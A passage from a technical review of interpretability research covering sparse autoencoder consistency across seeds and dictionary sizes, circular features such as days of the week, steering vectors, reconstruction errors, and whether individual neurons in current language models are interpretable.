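When $\lambda$ is positive, the "dog" latent has a different direction, but both latents still fire on the same texts as before. Setting $\lambda = -1$ produces absorption, because the "animal" latent's activation becomes $z_1 - z_2$, which is zero when the two features are equally strong. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. That would make $z_1 - z_2$ negative, which their autoencoders do not allow. Their theorem therefore concerns which texts activate each latent, not its direction.

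### Testing the predictions

If the theory is right, many latents in small dictionaries should appear in all larger ones, dictionaries trained on different text should share their common features, and large enough dictionaries should represent both general and specific concepts. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from about 90 million texts, raising L0 from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

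The table shows the share of decoder directions that had a match with at least 0.7 similarity. For the Gemini model, it also compares dictionaries of the same size that started from different seeds.

| Latents | Gemini: match in another seed | Gemini: match at every larger size | Nemotron: match at every larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 51% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 69% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% | 39% |

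About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match at all five larger sizes. This is strong evidence against the view that larger dictionaries just replace general latents with more specific ones. At 32,768 latents, changing the dictionary size reduced matching only slightly more than changing the seed did. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

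These figures are limited evidence because a mixed latent in a small dictionary can meet the 0.7 threshold when matched with a purer latent in a larger one. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures "molecules", which should split into "atoms" in a large enough dictionary. But they used the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms, and some of those latents could also be mixtures.

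They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched, depending on the pair of dictionaries. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, gave at most 15% and usually close to zero, so the overlap probably doesn't come only from similarities between the collections. But PCA is easy to beat here, because when the data vary almost equally along two directions, a small change in the data can rotate both.

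To test hierarchies, the researchers used words grouped by their first letters, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by biological category. On average, single latents identified both broad and narrow groups best in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In some cases a general latent disappeared as dictionary size increased, then returned at larger sizes. The Gemini dictionaries detected words starting with "a" less well at medium sizes, where latents for particular two-letter beginnings replaced the general one, but recovered at the largest sizes.

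Size may not explain why these latents returned, because the larger dictionaries also had a higher L0. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries an L0 of 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents, which fits the synthetic experiments in which a low L0 produced incorrect latents.

Embedding models are also an unusual test case because each vector represents a whole text, whereas the other autoencoders in this debate mostly used activations at individual tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on the residual streams of language models.

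### Similar latents in different models

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second one-layer model from a different random starting point and ran a sparse autoencoder on it. The activations of one of the resulting latents correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic-script latent from the first model. The original latent's correlation with the researchers' own score for Arabic script was lower, at 0.74, so the two latents have more in common than that score measures.

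However, Arabic script is a favourable example. Distinguishing it is useful for any model trained on multilingual text, and two good detectors of it would correlate strongly even if the rest of their dictionaries differed.

Peng and colleagues compared whole dictionaries of 131,072 latents each for their two embedding models. About 11,000 latents, or 8%, had a partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to about 27,000, or 21%. The matches include latents for specific topics such as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. So different models share many latents, but most latents in these dictionaries had no close partner in the other model.

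### When two runs should agree

Nelson and colleagues ask when two training runs of an autoencoder should produce the same result, a narrower question than whether the autoencoder finds the true features. They compare both the dictionaries and which latents fire on each input, because two runs can learn the same dictionary but differ in which latents fire.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), ignoring their lengths. The vector (3, 3) is three times the first plus three times the second, and also twice the third plus twice the fourth. Both decompositions are exact and use two latents, so two autoencoders with this dictionary could represent the same activation with entirely different latents.

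Nelson and colleagues proved that two runs will nearly agree on both the dictionary and the activations under four conditions:

- Both runs have low reconstruction error on essentially every input.
- The latents that fire on any two inputs, taken together, have sufficiently distinct directions.
- Combinations vary enough that, for example, no two latents always fire together.
- The strengths within each combination vary freely.

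The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While checking the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, the researchers found that their original condition on strengths was too weak, so they replaced it.

These conditions resemble the ones for atomic features, but the condition on distinct directions applies only to combinations that actually occur. Researchers can therefore estimate how well a trained autoencoder satisfies it. The theorem does not show that the shared dictionary is the model's true basis.

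On a real language model, separate training runs produced different dictionaries even when reconstruction error was low. Nelson and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, with 40 active at a time. Between two ordinary TopK runs, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, and about 23 of the 40 latents active on a given input corresponded. Allowing negative activations raised these figures to 0.87 and about 31 but made reconstruction slightly worse. A version with a many-step encoder and a penalty on overlapping directions had the lowest error, but its similarity was only 0.80 and about 22 latents corresponded. On artificial data, that version had recovered almost identical dictionaries in every run.

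This does not contradict the theorem, because the errors on Pythia-160M were still far from zero. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Alternatively, the activations may lack the structure that the artificial data had.

### How far the results can be reconciled

The measurements conflict less than researchers' conclusions do. With 32,768 latents, Peng and colleagues found that 54% matched across seeds, and Paulo and Belrose found 42% with a stricter matching rule and a different kind of model. Both found less agreement in larger dictionaries, and in all of these studies the common latents were generally the most likely to reappear.

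Disagreement between dictionaries about rare latents is not strong evidence against a true basis. Suppose a model has 20,000 equally rare features and two dictionaries each learn a random 10,000 of them. Only about half of the latents in one dictionary will match a latent in the other, even though every latent corresponds to a true feature. This could explain why clearly interpretable latents appear in one run and not another.

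The type of autoencoder also makes a large difference. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Variation reconstructed | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

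If there is a true basis and training works well, separate runs should find the same latents. But agreement between runs does not prove that the latents are true features, because the runs can share a mistake. For example, a latent for "starts with S" that does not fire on "short" lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed, so it could appear in every run. The L1 penalty and a low L0 both make runs more consistent, but the L1 penalty makes activations too small, and a low L0 can produce mixed latents.

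Researchers still dispute whether the disagreements would disappear in large enough dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that autoencoders seem to diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues expect mixed latents to separate into stable atoms. Paulo and Belrose found only 30% agreement between seeds on Llama 3 8B at 131,072 latents, the largest size Peng and colleagues used. Peng and colleagues compared seeds only up to 32,768 latents, so their comparison does not show whether dictionaries for their embedding models would agree more at the largest size. The theory is also hard to refute while the true number of features is unknown, because its supporters can attribute any remaining mixture to too few latents or the wrong L0.

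The unstable latents in GPT-2 suggest a different explanation, that some concepts occupy several dimensions. No single direction within such a region would be the correct one, and different training runs could divide the region differently no matter how large the dictionaries were.

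## Concepts that are not single directions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. A sparse autoencoder relies on three versions of this hypothesis: that each concept has one direction, that concepts combine by addition, and that a concept's strength is the distance along its direction. Experiments have challenged all three, but evidence against one does not necessarily count against the others.

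The post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak one, that only some are. The Arabic-script latent is good evidence for the weak hypothesis. A dictionary of single directions can be complete only if the strong hypothesis is true.

### Days and months in circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. Latitude and longitude take up two dimensions but could be two separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions.

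Researchers found circular features using sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An autoencoder should need several latents with similar directions to reconstruct a circle, so they grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles, which showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

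To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers found the plane in which the starting days formed a circle, then moved the activation to a different day's position. They replaced everything outside the plane with its average across all the questions. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the layer's entire activation vector. When they tried other positions in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle around the circle.

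This shows that the model reads the starting day from the circle, but not that it moves around the circle to find the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. The circle for the answer appeared only in later layers, after the addition. But the addition itself uses other circles, with periods such as 5 and 10, so these results are not evidence for single directions either.

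### Seven points or a continuous ring

If a model represents the seven days of the week as points on a circle, the positions between those points may also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar but small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far as clock times did. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train departure time by about a minute at most. An equally large change outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

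*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a close match between distances along curves in the activations and distances between the outputs they produce. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found that the output changed smoothly only when they steered in a late layer. In an early layer, it stayed nearly constant around each day and shifted quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

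Their results also support the other two assumptions. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not around it. When the two days were equally likely, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain, which is roughly what we would expect if scale represents strength.

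While searching for ordinary text that places the activation between two days, Gupta and colleagues tested whether the effects of context and weekday add. They took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and substituted each of the other six days. If the effects add, the preceding text should shift all seven points by the same amount rather than rotate them around the circle. It mostly shifted them together, and subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter within each weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius.

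### What an autoencoder does to a circle

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). An autoencoder has no biases and four latents, which point right, up, left and down in both the encoder and the decoder. The table shows the latents' activations.

| Day | Position | Right | Up | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
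| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

The reconstruction is perfect, but no latent represents the day of the week or any single day. The "right" latent fires on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and the "left" latent fires from Wednesday to Saturday.

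Rotating all four latents by 45 degrees leaves the reconstruction perfect and barely changes the L1 penalty, since the average total activation rises only from 1.27 to 1.28. Yet the latent that fired on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday now fires on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Two training runs could easily learn different versions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this is one reason dictionaries differ between runs.

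With seven latents, the autoencoder can have one for each day. Each latent points at its day and has a negative bias that stops it firing on the neighbouring days. The total activation is then exactly 1 on every day, so the sparsity penalty favours this dictionary. Each latent has an obvious meaning, and if Gupta and colleagues are right, there are no states between days for the latents to miss. But the latents' activations do not show that the seven days belong together or that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. That information is only in the angles between the decoder directions.

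If a concept varies continuously, this splitting has no natural end. Suppose data points lie all the way around the circle and the two nearest of $n$ evenly spaced latents reconstruct each point exactly. The average total activation is then

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. A one-step encoder can only approximate these activations when there are more than four latents, but the incentive to add more is similar. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on such a circle and found that each latent covered an arc. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

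Michaud and colleagues worried that common curved features could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. However, when points on a circle also varied in their distance from the centre, real autoencoders split the circle less finely. Points on the circles in GPT-2 vary in this way, so the problem may be less serious in practice.

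Bhalla and colleagues studied how five types of autoencoder represented concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years in Llama-3.1-8B. The autoencoders spread each concept over more latents than it had dimensions, and the latents partly duplicated one another. Among the latents for years, some fired every tenth year, according to the last digit, while others responded to the decade. Ideally, a small, fixed group of latents would cover all the dimensions that a concept occupies. In artificial data, this happened only when the number of active latents was about right, which is another reason why the choice of L0 matters.

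### One steering vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used steering to challenge the assumptions about strength and addition. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector $v$ such that, for four multipliers $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$, adding $\alpha_i v$ to a language model's activations made it do task $i$ and not the other three. One task was to write a response with negative sentiment. If scaling a vector changed only how strongly a concept was expressed, a larger multiple should produce more of the same behaviour.

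In another experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steered the model to a different task, but whose sum steered it to an unrelated third task. If concepts combined by simple addition, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

Both results could occur even if every concept the model uses is a direction. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are perpendicular directions for three tasks. Later layers do a task when the strength along its direction reaches 1, with $b$ overriding $a$ and $c$ overriding both. The vector $a + 0.5b$ produces the first task, but doubling it produces the second because the strength along $b$ reaches 1. The vector $a + 0.5c$ produces the first task and $b + 0.5c$ the second, but their sum produces the third because its strength along $c$ is 1. The concepts are still directions that add, but later layers respond to them nonlinearly, as we would expect in a network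 with functions such as ReLU.

Large steering vectors also do more than strengthen one concept. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* describes how adding a vector changes both the length and the direction of the activation. If the original activation has length 10 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it, adding a vector of length 5 turns the activation by 27 degrees, and adding one of length 20 turns it by 63 degrees. If the model then rescales the activation to a standard length, the original content shrinks to 89% of its former strength in the first case and 45% in the second.

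A common objection to results like Hewitt's is that gradient descent can find vectors the model would never normally use. Hewitt argues that there is no reason to consider vectors from sparse autoencoders, or from differences between average activations, more natural than optimised ones. Optimised vectors also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt challenges anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" in a way that excludes these counterexamples.

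That is a fair challenge, but the vectors' success at steering does not answer the objection. It shows that the model can respond in these ways, not that its activations vary along these vectors when it reads ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest that a direction could be defined as natural if ordinary inputs move the activations along it and the model responds as the proposed meaning predicts. Researchers could test Hewitt's single vector against this definition by checking whether ordinary text ever produces the four strengths, and whether it does so when the corresponding tasks are relevant.

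In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested four steering methods on 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT and decomposed the steering vectors into sparse autoencoder latents. The latents for the intended concept were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. A vector can therefore steer the model without containing the expected latents. This comparison is inconclusive, though, because either the vector or the latents could be a poor match for what the model uses.

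Hewitt acknowledges that the experiments do not rule out that some directions are truly linear, and argues only that researchers should not assume linearity. This is good advice for steering, because testing a vector at one strength, or two vectors separately, does not show what other strengths or combinations will do. The experiments provide less evidence about whether a dictionary can describe the activations that ordinary text produces.

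### Structure in reconstruction errors

If an autoencoder's only problem were having too few latents, its errors should consist of directions it has not yet learned and should shrink as the dictionary grows. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by using a linear map to predict the error vector, $x - \hat{x}$, from the activation vector. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error. A similar method explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size.

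The linearly predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, but in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the rest stayed roughly constant across a wide range of dictionary sizes at a fixed L0. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on each part, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its data less well and had less interpretable latents. The unpredictable part still increased the language model's loss about as much as its size would suggest.

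Curved features could cause such errors, but they are not the only possible cause. A better encoder reduced the unpredictable part of the errors only slightly, so the original encoder's mistakes probably explain little of it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty can also leave a feature in its errors when representing that feature would increase the penalty more than it reduced the reconstruction error. Structured errors therefore show that the dictionary is incomplete, but not that the missing concepts are curved.

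### Pieces of a larger object

A latent can be useful even if it represents only part of a concept. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model must keep track of the number of characters in the current line. The researchers found ten latents that each fired over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay on a curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of their variation.

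Usually two or three of the ten latents were active at a time, and together they reconstructed the curve closely. Changing the activation within the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line, so the curve affects its behaviour. Similar latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The latents helped them find the mechanism without knowing what to look for, but the curve made some steps simpler to describe. For example, an attention head compares the current count with the line width by rotating one curve to align with another. Describing that step with latents requires many separate interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax".

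Another response is to represent concepts as subspaces instead of directions, with as many dimensions as each concept requires. Engels and colleagues proposed this as a revised form of superposition, in which activations are sums of irreducible features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) implements this idea by grouping latents into blocks and limiting the number of active blocks instead of active latents, so one block is enough to represent a circle. The paper proves that, for a single feature considered alone, the best solution recovers its subspace.

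A true basis of this kind would need a unique plane for the days of the week, but not unique axes within that plane. The theory of atomic features, by contrast, requires a fixed direction for each feature. Researchers would still have to decide which dimensions belong together. Engels and colleagues' test for this is purely statistical, and in practice it gives a degree of irreducibility, not a yes-or-no answer. Researchers could also know the plane without knowing whether it contains a continuous ring or seven separate points.

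Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents after training, by which ones tend to fire together or exclude one another. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method recovered known groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider it a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups unreliable.

Researchers can also describe activations without assuming any list of directions or subspaces. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary text and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions sometimes included false details, such as a king whom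 the original text never mentioned.

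## What neurons in current language models respond to

Sparse autoencoders became popular after researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons directly. Two results from 2023 did much to discourage them. When researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons in their one-layer model for interpretability, the median score was 0 out of 14. In an automated study at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. In late 2026 several groups re-examined neurons with newer models and better tools, and most found them much easier to interpret.

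Much of the disagreement is about whether to examine a neuron's weak activations or only its strong ones. Anthropic's 2023 rating covered both, unlike the earlier SoLU evaluation.

### Two signs in one neuron

Many current language models use gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate $g$ and an "up" value $u$, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

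$$n = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into almost zero. A gate of 4 and an up value of 5 give an activation of 19.6. If the up value is −5 instead, the activation is −19.6, and the neuron adds −19.6 times its output vector to the residual stream. With a gate of −4, the activation is within 0.4 of zero for either up value.

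When the gate is well above zero, the activation is close to

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big].$$

Large positive activations therefore occur when the residual stream extends far along the sum of the neuron's two input directions, and large negative ones when it extends far along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the sum and the difference are roughly perpendicular in practice, so the two signs can detect quite different things. They treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. Cammarata also counts the signs separately and calls them the neuron's poles.

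This choice affects the results. If a neuron fires positively on Korean text and negatively on academic citations, each pole responds to one concept, but the neuron responds to two unrelated ones. The accidental sharing that Lecomte and colleagues found in toy models was of this kind. Many neurons in a model could therefore respond to two concepts even if every pole responded to only one.

### What counts as one job

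Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

A neuron can respond strongly to one concept and weakly to several related ones. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. Cammarata counts these weaker responses as offshoots of the main one. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations, the layer and what counts as "one thing". For strong activations alone, he estimates from fairly small samples that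 about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to respond to unrelated concepts, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the auditing tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. This correction seems right, but correcting only the apparent mixtures can raise the estimated share of single-concept neurons, since people can link almost any two concepts if they look long enough. One control would be to combine text from randomly chosen pairs of neurons and count how often judges find a single explanation for the combined text.

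Cammarata explains why concepts share a neuron with what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds new concepts that branch off from those it already covers. He followed one neuron through training as it detected first the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call this mixture arbitrary, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", but "diy" connects the two.

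Goodfire develops commercial interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe that networks can be understood. But this interest does not clearly favour neurons over sparse autoencoders. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive published by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, presents autoencoders as a breakthrough in resolving superposition. Cammarata is also arguing against conclusions he helped establish at OpenAI and in *Zoom In*.

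### The vision examples again

Cammarata has also reinterpreted the circuit in *Zoom In* that seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons. He and his colleagues thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover, but he now says that no later neuron uses the combination needed to recover it. He regards the circuit as ordinary generalization and composition, and he knows of no other published circuit with the form this kind of storage would take.

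He also thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts has been misread. The neuron still responds to both, but he explains the mixture differently, which affects how much we can infer from it about other neurons. If networks combine concepts only because they don't interfere with one another, any two concepts might share a neuron, but if neurons add concepts related to those they already respond to, a researcher can hope to find the connection.

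Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. The original had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which he blames on architectural problems in the later layers and weak tools for studying them. He kept the size and training data the same but added newer architectural improvements intended to help deep layers learn. He found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret in the new version. A shortage of neurons therefore cannot have been the main reason the original neurons were so hard to interpret.

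InceptionV1 is a weak test of what happens when neurons are scarce, however. It sorts images into 1,000 classes, and its last layer has 1,024 channels, which researchers treat as its neurons. In the simplest calculations, cross-entropy stops favouring shared neurons when there is about one neuron per class. Cammarata's smaller versions are more informative. He trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts. A single neuron might cover many kinds of car, where a larger network had several specialised car neurons.

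### Descriptions that predict activations

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. A neuron's influence came mostly from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

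They then traced which earlier parts of the model caused each neuron's strong activations and which later parts used its output, and clustered these small circuits into groups called modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron responded mainly to Colorado but also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

A mode is a job within the network rather than a concept in the text, so two unrelated subjects may belong to one mode if they activate a neuron through the same components and have the same effect. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions, though they say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

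They also had AI agents investigate neurons and describe them in ordinary language, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's activations token by token. Using the predicted values for strong activations repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
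- An agent wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text.

The 95% figure has the same weakness that Zhang and Wang found in tests of latents, since a description can omit a neuron's second concept and still score well. Predicting activations is a harder test, because if a description omits a concept, the damage stays unrepaired wherever that concept activates the neuron strongly. The third test shows that a description captures something the neuron responds to, but a description could pass by capturing only one concept.

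### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

A neuron that responds to a strange mixture of text may have a simple effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines what neurons add to the residual stream.

Each neuron's output vector was read with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian describes how small changes at one point in a computation affect a later point. Averaging Jacobians over many token positions gives a linear map for each layer, which can translate a vector into tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions have very noisy Jacobians that corrupt the average, and they developed an improved version that mostly discards these positions. The readings are useful evidence about what a vector means, but they can contain errors.

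Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Whether we call a neuron polysemantic can depend on whether we examine its inputs or its outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts have little in common, but the neuron makes the same name more likely in both. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John at all.

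In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful without any extra training. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons' output vectors also steered models about as well as trained methods did. But a neuron, like a latent, can be useful even if it responds to more than one concept.

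### Weak activations and rare phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the most direct comparison between strong and weak activations. They tested how easily text that activated one unit could be distinguished from text that activated another. They did this for neurons and for the units of transcoders, which imitate an MLP using sparse units. With only the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder units. With examples from the full range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the transcoder units' scores. A neuron's weaker activations often formed several coherent clusters.

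Neurons look as if they respond to a single concept when only their strongest activations are considered, but to a mix of concepts over their full range. Newer studies give more weight to strong activations, which may explain much of the change since 2023. This weighting is reasonable because Tigges and colleagues found that removing weak activations did little harm on average. But the effect could still be large on rare text, so someone looking for an unusual behaviour might need the weak activations.

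Neurons also rarely respond mainly to one specific phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and found the neuron and the transcoder unit that best detected each one. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each neuron or unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder units and almost none of the neurons. Yet the neurons had averaged 0.988 in the original detection test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a neuron can separate a phrase from ordinary text very well while responding mainly to something else.

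In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the match rate rose to 20.1%. We would expect this if neurons cover broader categories when there are too few for each phrase to have its own.

In the later layers of many models, more than half of all transcoder activations came from units whose input and output directions both matched those of a single neuron. These units fired about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so the transcoder had learned more selective versions of those neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that such units may be the only consistent neuron-related structure that transcoders learn.

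Their comparison of two random seeds supports this better for small transcoders than for large ones. In a transcoder with 32,000 units, about 9,800 reappeared in another run, and 7,600 of those closely matched neurons. In the largest transcoder, with a million units, 22,000 reappeared, but fewer than half of those (10,500) closely matched neurons.

It makes sense that neurons reappear in transcoders. An MLP's output is by construction a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, so we already know a set of directions that the network uses for this computation. We have no equivalent set for the residual stream, because attention and every earlier layer also contribute to it.

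### From single neurons to whole behaviours

Even if every neuron had a single function, researchers would still need to know how many neurons produce a given behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, so the neuron circuit was as small as one built from autoencoder latents.

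Earlier comparisons favoured latents partly because they counted the components of the MLP's output as neurons, instead of using the neurons' own activations. The MLP's output is the sum of all its neurons' output vectors. Circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from activations, probably because only the activations have a privileged basis.

Some behaviours need far fewer neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used 10 million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered on the same prompts. They tested each group by removing it, and then by keeping it and removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

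One group of six neurons in six layers makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing all six changed the next-token probabilities drastically, with a median relative entropy of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept only these six and four others that are active on a wide range of text, out of 86,016 neurons in the six layers, the median was only 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost nothing, because the others could make up for it. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

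A group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 layers on only 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues, mostly at Goodfire, say that the remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or groups that their method failed to find.

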